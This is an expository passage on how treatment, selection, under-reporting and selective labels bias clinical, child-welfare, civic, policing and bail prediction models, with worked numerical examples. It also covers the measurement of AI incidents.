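If a model includes treatment as a feature, a doctor can switch it from "yes" to "no" and compare the predicted risks, but the comparison can mislead. PREDICT, a model built on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and a cholesterol ratio of 3.5, it estimates a risk of 15% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 11% if she doesn't.

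She shouldn't stop taking the drugs because of these figures. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure. That history also makes cardiovascular disease more likely, but PREDICT leaves it out. It is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. The 11% applies to women whose blood pressure is 120 without drugs, and stopping the drugs would not make her one of them.

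Restricting the data doesn't solve the problem. If PREDICT's developers had trained it only on people who weren't taking the drugs, it would still give her about 11%, because those people were healthier to begin with. Models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, have the opposite restriction. A review found 58 studies of such models, all of which used only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide which new patients should get it. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, was likewise trained only on people who had the operation, though some have suggested using it to decide whether to operate. Patients whom surgeons turned down may differ from those who had surgery in ways the model doesn't capture.

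Restricting the data to one group of people can mislead even when the restriction has nothing to do with treatment. Several models developed on heart patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with obesity, which could suggest that heart patients should gain weight. Van Geloven and colleagues attribute this to *selection*, meaning that the way people got into the data created the pattern. Obesity is a major cause of heart conditions, so heart patients without it are more likely to have another cause, such as a harmful gene, which may be deadlier.

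Suppose that 1,000 heart patients have obesity and 300 don't, and that each group includes 100 carriers of a dangerous gene. Without obesity, 30% of carriers and 5% of the others die. Obesity raises each risk by two percentage points, to 32% and 7%. Overall, 9.5% of the patients with obesity die, compared with 13.3% of those without. Obesity looks protective, although it raises the risk of death for every patient who has it, because only a tenth of the patients with obesity carry the gene, compared with a third of those without.

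*Mediation* causes a different error. A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. For example, smoking causes lung disease, which makes Covid-19 deadlier. A study of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom found a lower rate of Covid-19 death among smokers in a model that also included respiratory disease. Such a model compares smokers with non-smokers whose lungs are in a similar state, so it leaves out much of the harm that smoking does. The researchers warned against interpreting the result as causal, but policymakers in France nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people from infection.

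Removing part of a harmful effect should make smoking look less harmful, not protective, so mediation is probably not the full explanation. Van Geloven and colleagues call mediation one likely mechanism and say a second may have contributed.

A model that ignores treatment estimates people's risk under current care, as the pneumonia models did. QRISK3, which British family doctors use to decide who should start cholesterol-lowering statins, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers ignored that some people in the data began taking statins during those years. If 12% of a group of similar people would develop the disease without statins, and half of them start statins early on, reducing their risk to 8%, the model would estimate the group's risk at 10%. A doctor who offers statins only to people with a risk above 11% would then offer them to nobody in the group,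 although everyone's risk without statins is 12%.

Some developers count the treatment itself as a bad outcome. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of models for Covid-19, discusses outcomes defined as death or admission to intensive care. A model trained on such an outcome gives high scores to patients in imminent danger and to those whom doctors had already given priority for an intensive-care bed. For pneumonia patients, this outcome would probably have led a model to treat asthma as raising risk rather than lowering it, but the model would be predicting doctors' decisions as well as patients' danger.

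### Patient falls in hospital

Precautions can hide the danger to most patients in a hospital. At three Johns Hopkins hospitals, nurses use a checklist to score how likely each patient is to fall. Patients with high scores get measures such as bed alarms, extra rounds or constant monitoring. Patients fell during 0.92% of about 54,000 hospital stays, and about 80% of the stays involved at least one intensive precaution. When a patient with a bed alarm doesn't fall, nobody can tell whether the alarm prevented a fall or was unnecessary.

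*Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) deals with this uncertainty by redefining the label. The researchers labelled a stay high-risk if the patient fell, whatever precautions the nurses had taken, and low-risk if the patient neither fell nor received any intensive precaution. Of the 46,991 stays, 38,643 had intensive precautions and no fall. The researchers left these unlabelled, so only 8,348 stays, or 18%, remained for training and testing.

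The researchers then adjusted the points for each checklist item to separate the two labelled groups. In the test data, the revised checklist placed 48% of high-risk stays in its top category, up from 30%, and 84% of low-risk stays in its bottom category, up from 71%.

Labelling stays this way is more careful than just recording who fell, but some labels may still be wrong. A patient with a 5% chance of falling without precautions still has a 95% chance of not falling, so many of the stays labelled low-risk may have been fairly dangerous. The test also covers only the two extremes. As the researchers acknowledge, the new scores may work less well for the kind of patient who usually gets precautions, which describes most patients at these hospitals.

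In the companion paper *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) took the label from the precautions themselves. They looked at overlapping three-day windows covering at least half of a stay. A stay counted as high-risk if each window had six or more intensive precautions, and low-risk if each had no more than one. They also labeled a few other stays high-risk because the precautions matched those that had preceded a patient fall elsewhere. They describe the result as an "indirect, decision-informed measure" of risk, since it reflects what the nurses thought and did.

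The nurses' judgement contains information about the danger. Patients fell in about 1.6% of the stays labelled high-risk and 0.5% of those labelled low-risk, even though the high-risk patients had far more protection. Still, 108 of the stays with a fall were labelled low-risk. Reweighting the checklist improved the score for patients whose danger the nurses had seen, but not for those whose danger they had missed. Among the 221 high-risk stays with a fall, the original checklist placed 108 in its top category, and the two reweighted versions placed 156 and 163 there. Among the 108 low-risk stays with a fall, the original placed 15 in the top category, and the reweighted versions placed 13 and 14.

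The choice of label also affected what the checklist counts as a warning sign. Medical equipment attached to the patient adds no points in the version trained on falls, but adds more points than before in the version trained on precautions. Both versions used data from the same three hospitals over nearly the same period.

### Treatment thresholds

Doctors often start a treatment when a test result passes a round number, and this can make sicker patients look safer than healthier ones. Creatinine, for example, is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose that without treatment, the risk of death is 10% at a level of 2 milligrams per decilitre, 15% at 3, 20% at 4 and 25% at 5. A treatment brings the risk to 12% at any level, but doctors give it only at 5 or above. The recorded risks are then 10%, 15%, 20% and 12%, and a model trained on them rates the patients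 with the worst kidneys as safer than those at 3 or 4.

Lengerich and colleagues simulated this process and then looked for signs of it in intensive care records from a Boston hospital. In the simulation, risk dropped suddenly when a threshold was applied strictly, and peaked and declined gradually when it was applied loosely. In the most recent of three data sets, with 76,540 hospitalizations, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 and lower at levels above 5. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.

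Sodium showed a similar pattern. Levels of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre are healthy. The risk of death rose as levels passed 145 but began to fall at 150, and patients above 155 were less likely to die than those at 145. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the higher levels. The pattern appeared in all three data sets, which span three decades.

This evidence is stronger than any given for the asthma case, because the researchers could see that treatment increased where the risk declined. It doesn't prove that treatment caused the decline. Many patients with very high creatinine may have lived with kidney failure for years, and they may differ in other ways from patients whose kidneys have just begun to fail. If so, giving dialysis at lower levels might save fewer lives than we would expect from the curve. Lengerich and colleagues say that definite causal claims would require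 prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time.

The researchers also see a use for these patterns, since a peak in the middle of a risk curve may show where patients are not getting a treatment that works for sicker people. In the invented example, extending the treatment to patients at 3 and 4 would lower their risk to 12%. A hospital that used the trained model to ration care would instead take treatment away from patients at 5, because their recorded risk was low.

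### What readable models can catch

Caruana, Lengerich and their colleagues recommend readable models as a safeguard, and the pneumonia data support that recommendation. Doctors who looked at the models' graphs could find the asthma pattern in minutes, along with two similar patterns that had gone unnoticed for twenty years. The graphs also exposed oddities in the data. For example, the heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, which left no values in that range.

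Doctors can't tell from a graph alone which odd patterns are errors. The pneumonia model's risk score jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's insurance or their willingness to seek care, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though they say the second jump may also be an accident of the model. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the graph looks the same under all of them. Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease further before anyone edits the model.

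Doctors are also likely to investigate only patterns that surprise them. If intensive care in the invented hospital had cut deaths among asthma patients to 110 instead of 80, both groups would have had a recorded risk of 11%. The asthma graph would have been flat, so probably nobody would have questioned it, even though asthma patients would still have been in much greater danger at home. The automated search that Lengerich and colleagues built has a similar limit. It looks for sudden jumps and for peaks in the middle of a curve, so it can miss a treatment that only makes a rising curve less steep.

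Building medical knowledge into a model can remove the warning that a negative weight would give. In both studies of patient falls, the researchers did not let any checklist item have a negative weight, because every item should raise the risk. In the version trained on patient falls, the weights for equipment dropped to zero, the lowest value allowed. Equipment may carry no information, or the data may have favoured a negative weight, as they did for asthma. The researchers suggest that patients with equipment may have been monitored more closely, which would fit the second explanation. A model without the restriction would have shown which explanation was right.

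A model's size limits how much of it people can check. Caruana and colleagues also built a readable model of hospital readmissions, with 3,956 features for each patient. They examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Such a check explains individual predictions, but it would easily miss a misleading pattern that affects a small group.

After a doctor has found an error and is sure of its cause, the model still needs a new value. Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In the invented hospital, the model without the term would predict a 9.5% risk for every patient, far below the 24% that asthma patients would face at home. Redrawing the graph requires someone to decide how much asthma raises the risk, and a database of hospital patients can't supply that number.

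## Harm that nobody records

Few deaths on the roads or in hospitals go unrecorded, but child abuse mostly happens at home and usually enters official data only if somebody notices it and calls a hotline. If the people who make those calls stop seeing children, reports can fall by thousands without any child becoming safer.

### Child abuse reports when schools closed

Florida's schools closed on March 16, 2020, according to The Journalist's Resource. In *Suffering in Silence*, Baron, Goldstein and Wallace (2020) estimated that the state received about 15,000 fewer allegations of child maltreatment in March and April than expected, a drop of 27%. Those figures imply that it received about 41,000 allegations instead of about 56,000.

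The expected number is an estimate, based on county-level records, of how many allegations Florida would have received in an ordinary spring. Allegations normally fall during school holidays and rise again when schools reopen, so a projection has to follow the school calendar. *New research outlines school closing impact on child abuse reporting*, from the Child Welfare League of America, explains that the researchers started from these past patterns and adjusted for economic and other factors.

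School staff report more suspected maltreatment than any other group. To find out whether their absence explained the fall in reports, Baron and colleagues used detailed data on staffing and spending in each school district, and concluded that the closures were the main cause. Such a test can help because the pandemic reached every county, but some counties had more school employees who might notice a bruise. If families had just become calmer, the fall should have had little to do with school staffing. The test isn't conclusive, since well-staffed districts may differ in other ways that also affect maltreatment.

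The 15,000 missing allegations don't correspond to 15,000 abused children, because some allegations are unfounded and several can concern one child. The same applies to the researchers' national estimate, reported in Chalkbeat's *School closures meant 200K child mistreatment allegations went unreported*.

### Did maltreatment fall too?

Some people read the drop in reports as good news. Anna Arons argued in *An Unintended Abolition* that maltreatment in New York City had declined. She reasoned that if abuse had gone unseen in the spring, reports should have surged when schools reopened in September, but they rose only as much as in a normal autumn. In *JAMA Pediatrics*, Robert Sege and Allison Stephens took the national fall in hotline calls as a sign that physical abuse had not increased.

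Child Welfare Monitor's blog post *Did child maltreatment fall under COVID-19?* disputes both arguments and notes that only a quarter of New York's children went back to classrooms that September. A missed report may also never be made later, because bruises heal and a teacher who would have called in both spring and autumn still calls only once in autumn.

The drop in reports from school staff explains roughly half of the national fall in referrals. Between April and June 2020, American hotlines passed on 484,152 referrals for a response, 22.8% fewer than a year earlier. School staff had made about 21% of reports in 2019, and their reports fell by 58.4%, which accounts for about 12 percentage points of the total fall. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because school staff make more of the reports in term time. Reports from everybody else must have fallen by about 13%. Doctors and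 social workers were also seeing fewer children, which could explain that fall, but so could a real decline in maltreatment.

Hospital data offer some support for a real decline in severe physical abuse. Maassel and colleagues found significantly fewer admissions for abusive head trauma at 49 children's hospitals than in the three previous years. Parents can't easily avoid taking a child with such an injury to hospital, so the loss of reports from teachers is a poor explanation for the drop. The researchers suggest that fewer children were alone with a male caregiver. Kaiser and colleagues found a sharp fall in visits and admissions for physical abuse at 52 children's hospitals, with no increase in severity. But a team at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose data cover about 73% of the country's emergency visits, found no change in the number of visits for abuse or neglect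 that ended in hospitalization. The findings may differ because the other two studies left out neglect.

States' count of child deaths from maltreatment also fell in fiscal year 2020, from 1,825 to 1,750. But states count a death in the year when officials attribute it to maltreatment, which may be a year or more after the child died, so the 2020 figure includes some deaths from earlier years.

Those who suspect that abuse increased point to a survey of 7,705 high-school students in the first half of 2021, in which 11.3% said that a parent had physically abused them. A 2011 survey found 5.5%, but it was done a decade earlier with different questions and methods. A review of 12 American studies found that domestic violence, which often occurs in the same homes as child abuse, rose by about 8% after stay-at-home orders.

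The 27% drop in Florida could reflect both less maltreatment and less reporting. To produce that drop, the chance of a case being reported would have had to fall by 19% if maltreatment fell by 10%, or by 32% if maltreatment rose by 8%. The collapse in school reports makes it very hard to believe that reporting didn't change at all, but nobody has the data to tell whether maltreatment fell or rose.

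### What a screening model would learn

Some child-protection agencies use models to help decide which calls to investigate. Suppose an agency follows 1,000 toddlers and 1,000 schoolchildren, and 200 in each group are maltreated within a year. In a normal year, somebody reports half the cases in each group. Teachers make 60 of the 100 reports about schoolchildren and none of those about toddlers.

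If the schools then close for a year and nothing else changes, the agency still hears about 100 toddlers but only 40 schoolchildren. A model trained on that year predicts a risk of 10% for toddlers and 4% for schoolchildren, although the true risk is 20% for both. Adding the normal year to the training data raises the estimate for schoolchildren to only 7%. An agency that can't investigate every call would start passing over schoolchildren.

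Adding a feature that shows whether schools were open doesn't help, because the model would learn that closing schools more than halves the risk to schoolchildren. This resembles the rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients. In that case, though, the hospitals probably did prevent deaths, whereas here the same 200 children are maltreated whether schools are open or closed.

The error can also outlast the closure. Suppose the model gives a child a higher risk score if there are earlier reports about them. If a boy was harmed while his school was closed and nobody reported it, his history is clean when the school reopens, so his score is too low even if every new case is now reported. Deleting the closure year's labels from the training data wouldn't restore the missing reports.

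### Few incidents or few reporters

City governments face a similar problem with fallen trees and potholes, which they learn about mostly from residents. New York's 311 service, which takes non-emergency requests, receives over 3 million reports a year. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) explains when such data can show how readily people report problems.

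Suppose that m branches fall in a neighbourhood each month, and that each lies in the street for T days before somebody clears it. While it lies there, residents report it independently of one another at an average rate of λ reports a day, a pattern that statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance that nobody reports the branch in time is e^(−λT), so

recorded incidents = m × (1 − e^(−λT))

This is the simplest case of Liu and colleagues' Proposition 1, with T fixed at 10 days in both neighbourhoods. In the full version, T varies between incidents, so the exponential becomes an average. The city knows only the left-hand side. A small m with a large λ can give the same number as a large m with a small λ, and more months of data can't distinguish the two cases.

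| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Branches that fall | 100 | 45 |
| Reports per branch per day (λ) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Branches reported at least once | 39 | 39 |
| Later reports of the same branches | 11 | 51 |
| Total days between first report and clearance | 213 | 255 |

More than twice as many branches fall in A, but each has 39 recorded incidents, so a model trained on those records would rate the two as equal.

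The later reports break the tie. Once somebody has reported a branch, the city knows it is there, and any further reports depend only on how often residents report and how long the branch remains. If the city watches a branch for t days after the first report, the number of later reports has a Poisson distribution with mean λt. Adding up the log-likelihood over all the branches gives (total later reports) × ln λ − λ × (total days), plus terms without λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best estimate:

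λ = total later reports ÷ total days of observation

For A this is 11 ÷ 213, or about 0.05, and for B it is 51 ÷ 255, or 0.20. If the city also knows that branches lie for 10 days, it can estimate that there were about 100 branches in A and 45 in B. Liu and colleagues estimate reporting rates and delays, but not the total number of incidents, which would require knowing how long the unreported ones lasted.

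The calculation has to exclude the first report, because an incident without one never enters the data. Including it would give rates of 0.23 for A and 0.35 for B, making A's residents look almost as quick to report as B's. The end of the observation period can depend on past reports, since cities inspect a much-reported branch sooner, but it must not depend on future ones. Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a true reporting rate of 2. Ending the period when the incident ended gave estimates of 2.01 to 2.04, while ending it at the last report gave about 9. An estimate based on the raw count of incidents rose from 1.2 to 6.0 as incidents became five times as frequent, although the reporting rate stayed the same.

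### Reporting in New York and Chicago

Liu and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 reports about New York's street trees and over 900,000 reports to two Chicago departments. They used a regression to compare incidents of the same type and severity. In New York, residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems at about three times the rate of residents of Queens. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan as a whole and 4.3 in Queens. For damage involving roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to spot, the estimated averages were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens.

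People reported incidents faster in New York neighbourhoods that were denser and had higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. Reporting speed also varied widely between areas of Chicago, though some of the links with demographics were different. Earlier studies had often taken fewer recorded incidents in an area as a sign that people there report less. That would have been misleading in New York, where neighbourhoods with faster reporting had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree.

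Counting duplicate reports without accounting for time would also mislead. Manhattan had 1.12 reports per incident and Brooklyn had 1.67, yet the regression estimates a much higher reporting rate for Manhattan. Inspectors typically reached Manhattan's trees within about 2 days and Brooklyn's within about 9, so duplicates in Manhattan had less time to arrive. These averages don't show how much of the reversal comes from time and how much from the regression's other adjustments.

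The researchers knew roughly when trees had come down during Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on August 4, 2020, so they could check the predicted reporting delays against the real ones. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between the groups' average predicted and real delays was 0.88, but for individual incidents it was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing types of incident or neighbourhoods than at predicting when somebody will report a particular tree.

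### Where the duplicate method fails

The method assumes that different people report the same incident without influencing one another. A resident who calls five times violates this assumption, so Liu and colleagues used anonymized contact details to remove repeat callers. The method also needs the city to record duplicate reports. New York's parks department did this only for the 63% of requests that led to an inspection, so the estimates may not hold for the rest.

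More incidents had no duplicate reports than a simple Poisson process would produce. The main regression therefore treats about two-thirds of incidents as ones that could never receive a second report, such as a personal request to prune a tree. If some of these were ordinary incidents that few people bothered to report, the true reporting rates are lower than the estimates. Liu and colleagues obtained similar results without this adjustment.

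The method works only if incidents that look alike in the data are also about equally easy to report. Suppose that 100 branches fall in a neighbourhood. Half fall on a busy street, where residents report each one at a rate of 0.1 a day, and half fall behind a disused factory, where nobody goes and so nobody reports them. All the duplicate reports come from the street, so the method would estimate a rate of 0.1 a day and the city would infer that only 50 branches had fallen.

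Child abuse violates nearly all of these assumptions. Few people witness it, a teacher and a school nurse may discuss a child before either calls, and the first call can lead a family to keep the child away from both. Liu and colleagues say that the method doesn't easily handle private problems such as bed bugs or food poisoning.

Without duplicates, an analyst has to replace the missing information with assumptions. In *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing*, Wu, Jiang and Xie (2025) assume that similar or neighbouring areas have similar reporting habits, and that known features of each area largely predict its true number of incidents. Their algorithm looks for the true counts and reporting rates that best fit both assumptions and the recorded numbers.

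This gives a unique answer only if the formula for the true counts has no free constant. If it has one, doubling every true count and halving every reporting rate would fit the data equally well. The estimated overall level therefore depends on a choice about the formula, even if the data determine the differences between areas. This is a serious weakness when reporting falls everywhere at once, as it did when schools closed.

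### Crimes that victims don't report

Police forces use records of past crimes to predict where the next ones will happen. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police officers at the scene make about 6%, according to research cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024). The predictions therefore depend heavily on which victims call the police.

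According to Liu and colleagues, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines the downstream effects of mistaking the number of observed incidents for the rate at which incidents occur. Suppose one district has 1,000 burglaries a year and another has 800, but victims report 40% in the first and 70% in the second. The police record 400 and 560. If they assign patrols using a model that predicts these records perfectly, they send more to the district with fewer burglaries, even before those patrols add the crimes they observe to the data. If victims in the first district lose more faith in the police and report only 30%, its recorded burglaries fall to 300 and it looks even safer.

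Simulations can miss the effect of uneven reporting if they apply the same reporting rate to every area, because uniform under-reporting leaves the ranking of areas unchanged. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, uses a single reporting probability for every neighbourhood and lists this among its limitations.

Wu and Frias-Martinez tried to account for unequal crime reporting within their model. Their neural network predicts which census tracts in Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago will have crimes the next day. One part of it, called a gate, estimates each tract's reporting rate from eight census measures, including poverty, unemployment and the share of residents born abroad. The network uses these rates to adjust its crime predictions during training. The researchers found that its predictions were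 fairer across racial and ethnic groups than those of models without the gate, but less accurate.

The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret, because the researchers could test the predictions only against police records. In the burglary example, a model that correctly predicted the 1,000 and 800 actual burglaries would score worse than one that predicted the 400 and 560 recorded ones. The gain in fairness doesn't show that the reporting rates are right. Poverty may affect both the number of crimes and the share that are reported, and the records contain only the product of the two.

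A single reporting rate also combines two failures. Research in Kensington found that people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes, while police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents. In the warehouse example's terms, the first group had a low s and the second a low c. Wu and Frias-Martinez merge the two because police forces rarely release the data needed to separate them. A city could respond to unwillingness to report by building trust, and to rejected complaints by retraining the officers who record crimes.

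The gate also can't adjust for changes in reporting during the year, because its census measures stay the same all year. The crime data all come from 2020, when the share of Chicago tracts with property crimes, by the researchers' measure, fell from 23.5% in January to 16.6% in April, then returned to 23.5% in August. Thieves may have had fewer opportunities in April, or victims may have reported a smaller share of crimes.

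### Counting harm from AI systems

Harm can be missed in even more ways by databases of AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to appear in such a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

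Because the losses multiply, only 1.6% of cases reach the database if half pass each filter. If 60% pass each one, 4.7% reach it, so a modest improvement at every stage nearly triples the count without any change in harm. Some harms are also more likely than others to pass the filters. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user is much more likely to make the news than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English.

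The largest databases collect incidents differently. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. People submit reports to it by hand, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of them, so the count could drop if a few lost interest. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) incident monitor had 9,218 incidents. It gathers news stories automatically and groups those published within four days of each other, so it may list one event several times if newspapers return to it later.

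Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure a single harm, conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage it. Their results depend heavily on which measure is used.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
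| Distinct individual cases, OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

Most of the OECD monitor's apparent increase disappears once duplicates and general articles are removed. The last row reverses the trend. Chatbots seem to have become safer per conversation but to have caused more harm in total, because many more people were using them. Mengesha and colleagues give this pattern a weight of 59%, allowing for rough uncertainties. They give 10% to a rise in both use and harm per conversation, and leave the remaining 32% unclassified.

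That conclusion depends mostly on OpenAI's published ratings of how its own models respond in difficult conversations about suicide. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from these ratings that the share of undesired replies fell from about 60% in early 2025 to 8% by the end of the year. They applied these shares to every chatbot and to all conversations about suicide, including easier ones. Easier conversations probably go better, so the 60% is likely too high. The numbers of harmful conversations and of all conversations about suicide come from the same estimate of usage, so the fall from 60% to 33% is just OpenAI's ratings averaged over the year's conversations. If other companies' chatbots improved less, the true average also improved less.

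For most other harms, nobody knows how often people use the systems. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) contrasts this with self-driving cars, for which regulators can obtain the number of crashes and the miles driven. In hospitals it isn't even clear what to count. The denominator could be every output of a model, every decision a doctor makes with its help, or every patient visit during which it was running, and each would give a different rate. In hiring, nearly all the largest American companies use software to track applicants, but they don't have to disclose how many decisions it influences. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, proposes mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a shared database that would add insurers' private records to public ones.

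Mandatory disclosure would raise the count at first even if harm stayed the same, as long as the reports became public. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but it doesn't require the authorities to publish those reports together.

A database built on news reports could record fewer cases of a harm just as that harm becomes common, because newspapers favour harms that are new and dramatic. The first death linked to a chatbot gets far more coverage than the fiftieth. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out in comparisons between years, but press attention is unlikely to stay constant.

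## Decisions that determine which outcomes are seen

Harm can go unrecorded because teachers, residents or victims don't report it, whether or not anyone is using a model. In other settings, the institution that uses the model also decides whose outcomes anyone will see. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if it releases him. If it jails more defendants, it records fewer crimes by people on bail, even though the defendants are as dangerous as before.

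### Bail and selective labels

In what researchers call the *selective labels* problem, an earlier decision determines which cases have observed outcomes. A lender learns who repays only among the people it lends to, and a hospital has test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. An untested patient may still have the disease, and a later test could detect it, but no later check can show what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

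Let Y be 1 if a defendant would commit a crime if released, X the information in his file, and D = 1 a decision to release him. The court wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that someone with that file would offend if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the observed outcomes instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among only those with that file whom a human chose to release.

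Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files, but a judge jails 40 who seem dangerous in the courtroom. Of those 40, 24 would have offended if released. Of the 60 she releases, 6 offend. A model trained on the released defendants estimates a risk of 10%, but the risk for the whole group is 30%. If a court trusted the model and released everyone, it would see 30 crimes instead of the 10 it expected. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the recorded risk is low because of a precaution that the court would remove by following the model.

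The gap would disappear if judges relied only on the file and otherwise released people at random. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels under this assumption as data "missing at random". An analyst can then weight the released defendants to make up for those who were not released. If judges release a quarter of the defendants with a certain file, each one released counts as four. The paper combines these weights with a model of the outcomes to get a *doubly robust* estimate, which approaches the true value in large samples if either the release probabilities or the outcome model is correct.

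In the example, all 100 defendants have the same file, so weighting counts each of the 60 as 1.67 people and the estimate stays at 10%. The court's data can't show that the assumption is false, because they don't include what the judge noticed.

### Lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposes a method called contraction for evaluating a model even when judges act on unrecorded information. Contraction relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

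Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 offend. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 126 offend. To test a model, an analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 and treats the 200 with the highest risk scores as jailed. The other 700 were actually released, so the analyst can count how many offended. If 98 did, a court using the model would have jailed as many people as the strict judge did, and 28 fewer defendants would have offended.

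Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this idea to bail in New York City. They trained a model on cases heard between 2008 and 2013, using only information available to judges at the hearing, and compared its choices with those of stricter judges. In one policy simulation, the model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

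Contraction works only if the judges have similar caseloads. If the strict judge works the night shift and sees more violent defendants, the 126 crimes committed by defendants she released are a poor measure of her judgement. The analyst can simulate jailing people whom the lenient judge released, but can't simulate releasing any of the 100 she jailed, because no one observed what they would have done if released. If the model would have freed 40 of them, the figure of 98 reflects the combined decisions of the lenient judge and the model, not the model's alone.

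Even a fair comparison covers only the outcome that the model predicts. A judge might reasonably accept more missed court dates to prevent violent crimes. Researchers are also still refining the statistics. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving on current heuristics.

### What remains without assumptions

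An analyst can set limits on the offense rate if everyone were released without assuming anything about the jailed defendants. Of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants, 100 were jailed and 180 of the others offended. If she had released everyone, between 0 and 100 of the jailed defendants would have offended, so the overall rate would have been between 18% and 28%. The strict judge's cases give a range of 12.6% to 42.6%. The width of each range equals the share of defendants in jail, so a larger sample of the same kind doesn't narrow it. Because the court assigned defendants at random, both ranges describe the same population, but the strict judge's range contains the lenient judge's and so doesn't narrow it further.

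Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, make the same point formally. Without restrictions on how people were selected, any rate from 0 to 1 among the unseen cases fits the data. They note that Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds under various restrictions. For example, if an analyst assumed that the lenient judge's jailed defendants were at least as likely to offend as those she released, but no more than twice as likely, the range would shrink to between 20% and 22%. Almost all of that precision comes from the assumption, and the 22% is justified only if the limit of "twice as likely" is.

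We can sometimes tell which of two models is better even when the bounds are wide. Suppose that the court's current model makes 250 mistaken yes-or-no predictions among the 900 released defendants, while a new one makes 200. The two disagree about 30 of the 100 defendants in jail. In the worst case for the new model, the current one is right about every jailed defendant, and the new one makes 30 more mistakes. Its total would then be 230, still below the current model's 250, so the new model is more accurate whatever the jailed defendants would have done. If the models disagreed about 80 of them, the new model's worst-case total would be 280, and we couldn't tell from the data which model is better.

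Liu, Molinari and Velez use this worst case to search for better models. They prove that when the current model fails a certain test, there is a single alternative that is more accurate for both of two groups, whatever the missing outcomes are, and that doesn't widen the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. The result applies to yes-or-no outcomes and requires some observed outcomes of each kind for every combination of people's features. The paper is a preliminary draft, and applications to real data are still in preparation.

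The worst cases may also matter more than the average. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives the range of values that conditional value at risk, the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases, could take when some outcomes are unseen. It also ranks cases by how much uncertainty learning each outcome would remove, relative to the cost of learning it. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which untested patients to test first.

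### When experts always decide the same way

Weighting can't work if defendants with a certain kind of file are never released. One released defendant can stand in for three similar defendants in jail, but in this case there is no released defendant to weight. Statisticians use the term *positivity* for the requirement that every kind of case has some chance of being seen.

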